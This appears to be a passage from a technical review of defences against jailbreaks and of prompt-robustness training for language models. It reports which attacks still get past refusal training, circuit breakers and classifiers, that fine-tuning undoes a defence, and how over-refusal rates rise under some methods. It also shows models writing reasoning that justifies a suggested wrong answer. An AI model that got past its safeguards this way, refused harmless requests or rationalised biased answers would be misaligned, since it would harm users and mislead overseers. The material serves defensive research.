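They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted requests, but at the last formatting token. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it. To tell the two effects apart, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. It normally answered no, but adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. This is good evidence that the two directions play different roles, at least in these small models.

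In some successful jailbreaks, the model's activations still marked the request as harmful, but the refusal signal was missing. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the activations resemble those for a harmless request instead. The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals also helps explain over-refusal, because when a model refused harmless requests, its activations usually marked them as harmless.

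Chua and colleagues extended the measurements to the model's replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Attacks that reworded the request did the opposite, and attacks that disguised it as code suppressed both. While the model wrote a harmful reply, both signals returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks, but only moderately for the code attack. The model complied with reworded requests even though they activated the refusal direction, so that direction alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

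*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the signal for harm grows as a harmful reply gets longer. The researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce a reply, and the signal was much clearer at those tokens than at the tokens of the reply itself. With the results on forced openings, this suggests that a model often detects the harm in its own reply but has not learned to stop.

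### Searching for the worst prompt

Adversarial training makes a model practise on attacks that work against it. Ideally, it would solve

min over θ of E[ max over t in T of ℓ(θ; t(x), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a clean prompt, y is the desired answer, T is the set of permitted edits and E is the average over the training prompts. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The inner step finds the edit that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to do better on it.

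For images, a program can approach the inner maximum by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a program has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens to add to a prompt. Search programs use gradients or trial and error to choose which sequences to test, but can test only a tiny fraction of them. Real attackers can also reword the request, translate it or spread it over several messages.

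Any search therefore finds a bad prompt, but not necessarily the worst one. Training can lower the loss on the prompts the search finds without lowering it on others. For example, role-play attacks almost never worked on Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The 28 attacks they tried on it had an average success rate of about 17%, but at least one worked for each of the 32 requests, so an attacker who could try them all would have succeeded on every request.

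### What adversarial training achieves

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how adversarial training depends on model size and compute. The researchers mostly used models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam, because this makes it clear whether an attack succeeded. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. In each round of training, the researchers added 200 new attacks against the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked.

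On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness but used more compute. Without this training, size did not reliably predict robustness. An earlier account of the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, reports that random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size.

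The robustness carried over to some new attacks but not to others. Models trained on strings at the end of the text also resisted strings found by a weaker search method. Larger models resisted strings inserted shortly before the end. But no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning, although only the position had changed.

Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders have to spend. To keep the success rate at 2%, the relationship was roughly

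attack compute ∝ (training compute)ˢ, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, attacks could eventually require more compute than the defence. This extrapolates from tests on classifiers attacked with short added strings, so it is weak evidence about chatbots and people who reword their requests.

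Latent adversarial training avoids the search over tokens by attacking the activations. Suppose f is the part of the model that turns a prompt into activations at some layer, and g is the rest. Training then solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where δ is a change to the activations and ε limits its size. Activations vary continuously, so a program can approach the maximum in small steps, as it can with pixels. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies this method with paired harmless and harmful answers, as well as a set of ordinary data.

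According to Howe and colleagues, such methods find useful attacks with less compute than the token search they used. But some of these attacks may correspond to no possible prompt, and a real prompt may change the activations by more than ε. A model that resists attacks on its activations may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks in text.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model to lose its way when it starts to produce harmful text. They use two sets of examples. One contains harmful replies, often without the requests that led to them, and the other contains ordinary conversations and some refusals. On the harmful set, the loss is

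max(0, cos(a, a′)),

where a is the original model's activations and a′ is the new model's activations on the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations away from those that produced harmful text. On the other set, the loss is the distance between a and a′, which keeps ordinary behaviour in place. (ACT, by contrast, pulls activations towards a target.)

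The method doesn't depend on how an attacker obtained the harmful text, so it should work against attacks not included in training. The table shows how often three versions of Mistral 7B complied with harmful requests.

| Test | Refusal training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an effective token string | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
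| Rewording by another language model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Forced opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average over ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

The adversarially trained model did best on the token search, the attack it was trained against, but rewording still worked 60% of the time. It also scored lower on a test of conversation, with 6.0 out of 10 compared with 7.6 for the model with refusal training and 7.5 for the one with circuit breakers. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the adversarially trained model came from an earlier project and had only supervised fine-tuning.

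On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% with almost no loss in general ability. However, Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using attacks from the same benchmark they later tested on, although with separate requests. Chua and colleagues got weaker results when they applied circuit breakers to two other models and tested them with four attacks. The average success rate fell from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The attacks also differed from those in the original study, so the method may just need retuning for Qwen.

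### Linking recognition to refusal

The evidence that models register harm without refusing led Chua and colleagues to their own method, HARC. It fine-tunes a small set of added parameters so that harmful text activates both directions, in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the reply. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations point along the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the target. Suppose m is 0.5 and a persona attack gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, a similar loss pushes both signals down. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

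The next table shows the average success rate of four attacks and the share of harmless requests that each model refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen 2.5 7B: attacks | Qwen 2.5 7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Supervised refusal training | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
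| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

An attack success rate means little on its own. RepBend, which bends activations along learned safety directions, gave Qwen the lowest attack success rate of all the Qwen versions because it made the model refuse nearly everything, including every harmless request on XSTest. DPO made Llama much safer, but Llama then refused almost half of the harmless requests. HARC kept both attack success and refusals of harmless requests fairly low without reducing the average score on tests of general ability. Adding DPO to HARC made Llama safer still but doubled Qwen's attack success rate, so a combination that works on one model can fail on another.

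Here too, the average makes the defence look stronger than it was against the code attack. HARC lowered that attack's success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. After the training, the 70B version of Llama resisted the other three attacks more than 99% of the time, but the code attack still worked in 24% of cases.

Chua and colleagues suggest that requests disguised as code activate neither direction, so the loss has almost nothing to amplify. This doesn't follow from the formula, because a cosine changes fastest when the activations are at right angles to the direction. More likely, the training examples included few such requests. Chua and colleagues propose adding disguised requests to the data that define the directions, which would also address that gap.

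### Reasoning before answering

A chatbot that answers immediately has to interpret a strange prompt, follow its instructions and judge its safety all at once. In *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk he gave after joining OpenAI, Wei (2024) proposes separating these tasks. In the simplest version, the model drafts a reply, checks whether the draft is safe, and returns either the draft or a refusal. He says this helps against most jailbreaks.

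Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 can reason about safety before they reply. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains them to consult written safety rules as they do so. Wei reports that the o1 models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o on a public benchmark and in OpenAI's own tests, though not perfectly. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues that also suggests reasoning helps, because giving a model more compute while it answers seemed to improve robustness reliably.

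Reasoning adds time and compute to every answer, including harmless ones. It also can't settle questions that the developer's rules leave open, such as Wei's example of where to draw the line between explaining how people did something dangerous in the past and helping someone do it now.

### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second model, a classifier, read the request, the reply or both, and block whatever looks harmful. This uses extra compute, and the classifier makes mistakes. When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones.

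Zhao and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained as a safety classifier, with their own Latent Guard. Latent Guard needs no second model because it reads the harmfulness signal from the main model's activations. The table shows how often each classified requests correctly, including jailbreaks that had worked on the main model.

| Requests | Llama 3 8B: Llama Guard 3 (%) | Llama 3 8B: Latent Guard (%) | Qwen2 7B: Llama Guard 3 (%) | Qwen2 7B: Latent Guard (%) |
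|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added token strings | 99.2 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreak templates | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 53.5 |
| Persuasion | 6.8 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 75.0 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 50.0 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 |

Llama Guard missed most of the persuasive requests and wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones. Latent Guard did better on both, but missed almost half of the template attacks on Qwen2. It also misses harmful requests that the main model fails to detect, so it would probably do poorly on the code attacks that left little trace in the activations of Llama 3.1.

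Wei and colleagues argue that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, because a weaker classifier can't recognize a harmful request in an encoding that only the main model can read. An attacker can also target the filter itself, since the models that Howe and colleagues attacked in their experiments were classifiers.

Adding a classifier can still help a lot. If the model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 10% of attacks, only 1% succeed, assuming the two fail independently. But an attacker will look for prompts that defeat both.

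### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt their methods have defeated defences that looked strong against fixed attacks, including filters for improbable text and some training methods that change a model's activations. The low success rates for circuit breakers and HARC are therefore best read as results against particular attacks. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it worked, and they say such tests are needed before making strong claims about deploying it.

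How much an attacker can adapt also depends on their access to the model. Wei thinks robustness is largely unachievable when attackers have the model's parameters, and very difficult when they can fine-tune it through a company's service. Chua and colleagues found that training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo their own method, HARC. They think it was easier to undo because it changes so little of the model, which is also why it preserves general abilities.

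Companies that keep their parameters private can prevent this kind of attack and combine several defences. The 2026 results for HARC come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters and no separate classifier, so we can't tell from them how well a commercial system with several defences would resist attacks.

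## Training on many phrasings of the same task

A jailbreak defence has to cope with prompts that someone wrote to defeat it. Ordinary rewording is an easier problem, because developers can collect typical phrasings in advance. They can then correct the model's answers for the effect of the phrasing, or train the model on many phrasings at once. (The next section deals with remarks that pull the model towards a particular wrong answer.)

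### Calibrating the answer probabilities

If a template biases a model towards one answer regardless of the question, an evaluator can measure the bias and remove it. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 study of GPT-3, does this with an input that has no content. One of its prompts showed GPT-3 a negative and a positive review, each with its label, and then asked it to classify the text "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would give each label 50%.

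The correction divides the probability of each label by the probability the same label received for the empty input:

score(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A").

Suppose GPT-3 reads a real review and assigns "Positive" a probability of 58% and "Negative" 42%. Without the correction, it answers "Positive". With it, "Positive" scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and "Negative" scores 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer becomes "Negative". The corrected answer is "Positive" only when its original probability is above 61.8%. For another prompt, the best threshold was 68%, at which the model classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

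In experiments, averaging the probabilities from three empty inputs raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 points. The method needs three extra model runs for each combination of template and solved examples. After that, each query requires only one extra division per label.

Calibration is limited because it applies the same correction to every question. Ok and colleagues tried a similar correction for letter preferences, and it hardly reduced the number of flips.

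A later variant, Batch Calibration, estimates the push from real queries. It takes a batch of B queries and subtracts each label's average log-probability over the batch:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σ log p(y | xᵢ).

This needs no extra runs, but it works best if all labels are about equally common. Suppose nine of ten reviews are positive, and an unbiased model always gives the right label a probability of 90%. The method treats the frequent "Positive" answers as a bias and subtracts more from "Positive" than from "Negative". "Positive" then needs a probability above about 85% to win, so if the model gave another positive review 80%, the method would label it negative.

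### Averaging over templates

A template ensemble asks the same question in N templates, f₁ to f_N, and averages the probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/N) Σ p(y | x, fᵢ).

Averaging over N templates takes N runs per query instead of one, and a single bad template can make the average wrong. For example, if a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5% under three templates, the average is 38% and the ensemble picks the wrong answer. A majority vote would pick the right one, because it is the more probable answer under two of the three templates. Voting also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available to users.

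Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, write the solved examples within a single prompt in different formats. They report that this makes various models less sensitive to format and improves their overall performance. The method needs no additional runs, but it applies only to prompts with solved examples.

### Mixing phrasings into the training data

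All these corrections stop working as soon as a user leaves them out. Training moves the cost to the developer, who pays it once.

In the simplest approach, the developer writes each training example in several templates and keeps the usual loss:

L = −(1/B) Σ log p(y | t(x)),

where x is an example, t is one of the templates, y is the desired answer and the sum covers a batch of B prompts. The model updates its parameters after each batch or group of batches.

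The formula doesn't specify which phrasings to put in the same batch. Sadrieh, whose master's thesis gave evidence that no template is best for every question, compared three schedules. The first shuffles all examples and templates freely. The second uses one template per batch and repeats the same examples in the next template. The third puts every phrasing of an example in the same batch, so a batch of 20 prompts in five templates contains only four different examples. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) studies the same schedules.

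In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model on reworded instructions, then add a second stage. They have the fine-tuned model judge similar responses and train it to prefer the better ones, so they don't need human ratings.

### Penalizing different answers

Mixing rewards the right answer under each phrasing separately. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), which Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, also compares the phrasings with each other. For a clean prompt and an edited version of it, the loss is

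L = λ₁ L_clean + λ₂ L_edited + λ₃ JS(p, q).

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the two prompts, and the λs are weights. For paraphrases, p and q are the model's token probabilities under each phrasing, averaged over the positions in the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart they are:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), with m = (p + q)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, here KL(p, m) = Σ p log(p/m). Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers a 90% probability under one phrasing and 60% under another. Then the average distribution m is 75% and 25%, the two KL terms are 0.072 and 0.054, and the divergence is their average, 0.063. It would be 0 if both phrasings gave 90%, and its maximum is log 2, or about 0.693.

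Because a model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer, the loss keeps the two ordinary terms.

PPCL requires the right answer to each training question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the answer the model gives to most phrasings, though that answer can be wrong. Where the model gives a different answer, or gives the majority answer with low confidence, training moves its response towards those it gives to phrasings where it is confident in the majority answer. Training skips questions with no majority answer.

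### Pulling internal representations together

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce quite different activations inside the model. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of the same name (CoIN) that tries to make these activations more similar while keeping those for different questions distinct.

As Sadrieh implements it, CoIN works on groups of four prompts. One is the anchor and another asks the same question in a different template. The remaining two ask a different question with a different answer, and one of them uses the anchor's template. That prompt matters most, because it looks like the anchor but means something else. The model reads each prompt together with its correct answer, and CoIN compares the activations h at the last token of the answer:

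L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ].

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its rewording, each s⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and a different question, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between these similarities. Sadrieh used the original value, τ = 0.05. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the other similarities are 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.14. Raising s⁺ to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.02. Training adds a weighted version of this loss to the ordinary training loss.

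Yan and colleagues tested CoIN on instructions that had been paraphrased or had changed characters, words or sentences, and report that it made models more robust. They note that they created the matching prompts only by paraphrasing, and that they could have tested more models and tasks.

### When phrasings pull in opposite directions

Sadrieh looked at how the gradients from different phrasings combine in a training step. For each parameter, the gradient measures how quickly the loss would rise if the parameter increased, so training lowers the parameter when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. A batch with several phrasings normally uses the average of their gradients. If those gradients have opposite signs, the average can be close to zero even though each one is large.

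Here is an invented example with two parameters and three phrasings:

| | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Plain average | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Parameter 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The plain average of the three gradients has a length of 0.05, which is 93% less than their average length of 0.67.

Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two methods, adapts a technique for combining separately trained models. It has three steps:

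1. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each phrasing's gradient to zero. (The table leaves this step out.)
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the sum. Both sums in the table are +0.1, so both signs are positive.
3. Average only the values with that sign. For parameter 1, this leaves A's 0.8. For parameter 2, it leaves 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.35.

Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it drops a random 20% of the values and divides the rest by 0.8, which keeps their expected size the same.

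The example also shows a weakness of merging. The gradients for B and C pointed the other way on parameter 1, but A's gradient was larger and alone determined the direction. A small step along the merged gradient would lower the loss on A and raise it on both B and C. It isn't obvious that such steps should make a model treat phrasings more alike, so merging needs support from experiments.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. This figure can overstate the conflict, because a parameter counts even if only one gradient has the opposite sign and its value is small. With five phrasings, which is close to the average in this experiment, random signs would conflict for 94% of the parameters. The gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, and averaging them reduced their size by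 about 20%, far less than in the invented example.

The conflicts were most common in the early layers. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt.

Merging doesn't increase the compute needed for a query, but training has to store a separate gradient for every phrasing. Five phrasings take five times as much gradient memory, which Sadrieh spread over several processors.

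### Five methods on 52 tasks

The papers that introduced these methods used different models, tasks and edits, so their results are hard to compare. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods under the same conditions, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (1 to 9 billion parameters). Its edits changed only the format, in the same ways as those of Sclar and colleagues.

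Three of the methods do not change the model's parameters: Batch Calibration, template ensembles with five templates, and sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalizes answers whose probability changes when random tokens replace part of the prompt. The other two fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. One of these trains on examples in many formats, and the other adds the Jensen–Shannon penalty from PPCL.

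The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. For each model, Seleznyov and colleagues measured the spread over ten formats on every task and tested whether a method reduced it. The table also gives each method's average rank by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of correctness that stays informative when one label is much more common than the others. Rank 1 is the best of five, and the ranking includes sensitivity-aware decoding.

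| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Rank, original tasks | Rank, one label in 90% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template ensemble | 4 of 8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LoRA on many formats | 1 of 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Batch Calibration was best at reducing format sensitivity and also raised the average accuracy of all eight models. Template ensembles reduced the spread across formats in half of the models but lowered accuracy, because one format in the ensemble sometimes did badly and brought down the average. Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last on both sets of tasks.

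Fine-tuning on many formats produced by far the highest accuracy but hardly changed the spread. The spread did not differ significantly from the baseline in six models, and it grew in one. The accuracy gain is unsurprising, since the fine-tuned models had seen up to 1,000 labelled examples of every task and the others had seen only two. Adding the Jensen–Shannon penalty made both accuracy and spread worse than fine-tuning on many formats alone.

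Seleznyov and colleagues then made one label account for 90% of the examples. Every method did worse, but Batch Calibration declined the most and fell behind the ordinary prompt, as one would expect from a method that favours predicting each label equally often. A developer who knows how common each label is could build that into the correction, but this is unknown in many applications.

With fine-tuning, new combinations of familiar separators and labels made little difference, perhaps because the training had not made the models robust to begin with. But when the training examples came from a different collection of about 50,000 instructions, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt, so most of the benefit came from practice on the same tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues acknowledge that a different training set or different settings might have transferred better.

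They also compared two ways of obtaining an answer. The standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across formats was about 16 points when the model had to write its answer, but less than 2 when the software compared the probabilities of the listed options. All eight models were less stable when they wrote the answer. Some of this difference may again reflect rigid scoring, because the software accepted only an exact match after tidying the text.

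Finally, they tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, both since superseded, on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, though it could still reach 8–10 points on individual tasks. By comparison, the average was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Majority voting over several templates lowered the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 with no loss of accuracy, and reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations. Of these methods, voting has the best evidence for users who can't retrain a model or see its probabilities, but it multiplies the cost of every query.

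### A comparison of the training methods

According to Sadrieh's 2026 thesis, he trained his four Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as answering questions, summarizing and judging sentiment. He tested them on other kinds of tasks, with templates they had not seen. He trained all the parameters of the two small models and used LoRA for the two larger ones.

He scored each written answer from 0 to 1 with Rouge-L, which measures its overlap in wording with the reference answer. To measure stability, he calculated the variance of a question's scores across its k templates,

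v = (1/k) Σ (sₗ − s̄)²,

where sₗ is the score with template l and s̄ is the question's average score. He then averaged v over the questions that the model solved with at least one template. Questions that a model always gets wrong have no variance, so including them would make a weak model look stable. This measure captures the interaction between templates and questions, which accounted for 54% of the gap between the best and worst results on a typical question.

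Each cell in the table gives the average score (out of 100) and then the variance.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B (LoRA) | Qwen3 8B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| All phrasings shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| One template per batch | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
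| All phrasings in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Shuffling all the phrasings gave the highest average score on three of the four models, and using one template per batch was best on the fourth. Neither method improved stability much in the larger models. Adding templates brought diminishing returns. On new examples of the training tasks, Llama 3.2 1B scored 58.1 after training with one template, 66.1 with two, 67.8 with three and 70.5 with an average of 5.3. More templates meant more training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. However,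 Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gains in early tests.

In the two small models, even the best single template, which Sadrieh picked after seeing the results, did not match shuffled training.

Gradient merging nearly halved the variance in the two small models. Prompt-TIES lowered it by 44% on Llama 3.2 1B and by 50% on Qwen3 0.6B, compared with training on the same data with all phrasings in one batch and no merging. The average score fell by less than a point. But on Llama 3.2 1B, Prompt-TIES scored four points lower than the best schedule, and Prompt-DARE scored six points lower.

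Lower variance did not always mean better answers. Sadrieh picked the six questions from a test of cause and effect on which the model from shuffled training had been least stable. Prompt-TIES answered four of them the same way under all seven templates, but one of those four answers was wrong. It said that a couple took some time apart because they got engaged. Almost any model would have looked steadier than the shuffled-training model on these questions, because Sadrieh chose them for that model's instability.

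### Why the penalties did not carry over

PPCL did well on Llama 3.1 8B but had the highest variance of any method on both Qwen models. Sadrieh therefore checked whether the penalty had at least made the output probabilities more alike. It had on the training tasks, where the divergence between phrasings for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.032 with shuffled training. This improvement was limited to familiar tasks and templates. On new tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, slightly higher than the 0.084 for shuffled training.

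As intended, CoIN also made activations at the last token of the answer much more similar for equivalent prompts than for different questions. But at the end of the prompt, before any answer, it separated questions no better than shuffled training did on Llama 3.2 1B. This may be partly because of the loss. The two equivalent prompts always have the same answer and the other two always have a different one, so a model can minimize the loss by representing the answer, without learning that the prompts mean the same thing.

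Sadrieh tested a remedy by applying the loss at the last token of the prompt. The separation there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3 0.6B, but the variance did not improve. The average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 points on Qwen. Across the other methods, better separation at that position had correlated with higher scores. Increasing the separation directly brought no benefit, which is stronger evidence than that correlation.

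The negative results apply to these versions of PPCL and CoIN. Sadrieh tuned the weight of the PPCL penalty on only one model and took CoIN's settings from the original paper. Still, Seleznyov and colleagues used different data and edits and also found that the Jensen–Shannon penalty did not help.

### Where the thesis disagrees with itself

The thesis is a single student's work, and some of its claims do not match its tables. It calls PPCL the best method on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but shuffled training had a slightly higher average score. It also calls gradient merging the most accurate method on Qwen3 0.6B, but shuffled training scored 54.8 and Prompt-TIES 54.1. The 57% figure for conflicting signs comes from Llama 3.2 1B alone. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was about 64%, and Sadrieh did not measure it for the Qwen models.

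More seriously, the main result depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh scored the models by whether they gave the correct option the highest probability, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by only 11% on Llama 3.2 1B and 2% on Qwen3 0.6B, compared with putting all phrasings in one batch. Prompt-DARE lowered it even less. Sadrieh reasonably prefers Rouge-L because users see written answers, not probabilities. But the gap between the two measures suggests that merging mainly makes the form of the output more uniform and does little to stabilize which option the model gives the highest probability.

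The size of the reduction in variance also depends on what counts as a solved question. In the main results, a Rouge-L score of 0.375 was enough, so an answer that shared only some words with the reference could count. When Sadrieh required a perfect score, merging still gave the lowest variance in both small models, but the reduction was only 25% to 35%.

The advantage mostly disappeared in the larger models. Prompt-TIES still lowered the variance of Llama 3.1 8B somewhat, but PPCL lowered it more, and neither method helped Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh suspects LoRA is the cause, because earlier work on merging models found that LoRA updates do not line up parameter by parameter. But the larger models differed from the small ones in both size and training technique, so the experiment can't show whether size or LoRA was responsible. Fully fine-tuning an 8B model with and without merging would help tell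 them apart.

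## Training a model to answer as if the misleading text were absent

When a prompt contains a misleading remark, the model's answer to the same prompt without the remark is usually better, so it makes a natural training target. Two neutral phrasings of a question don't give a consistency method such a target, because there is no reason to favor the answer to either one.

### Copying the clean answer

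Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5", and save its answer along with any written reasoning. Suppose it writes "2 + 2 = 4, so the answer is (A)".
2. Add a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is (B)", to make a wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the wrapped prompt, with the saved answer as the desired one.

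If w is the wrapped prompt and y the saved answer, the third step lowers

L_BCT = −log p(y | w).

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote y itself. The formula doesn't depend on whether y is right, so a model that wrongly answers 5 to the clean prompt would learn to answer 5 to the wrapped one too.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT (a separate project from HARC) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. BCT is meant to stop models from writing reasoning that justifies whatever answer the prompt favours. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose A. When the prompt favoured B, it argued that the oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Such reasoning can look sound, and it rarely mentions the prompt's bias towards an answer.

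The researchers trained the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 of its own saved answers, half with written reasoning and half without. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own answers. They chose the suggested option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested instead of ignoring the suggestion.

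To measure the effect, they used the biased reasoning rate:

BRR = P(suggested wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(same answer | clean prompt).

If a model picks a wrong option 30% of the time when the user suggests it and 10% of the time otherwise, the BRR is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 10% excludes mistakes that the model would have made without the suggestion.

The table shows some of the results in percentage points. The control model received further training on its own answers to clean prompts. The figures for "Are you sure?" and the order of the options measure how often the model changed its answer.

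| Misleading feature | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
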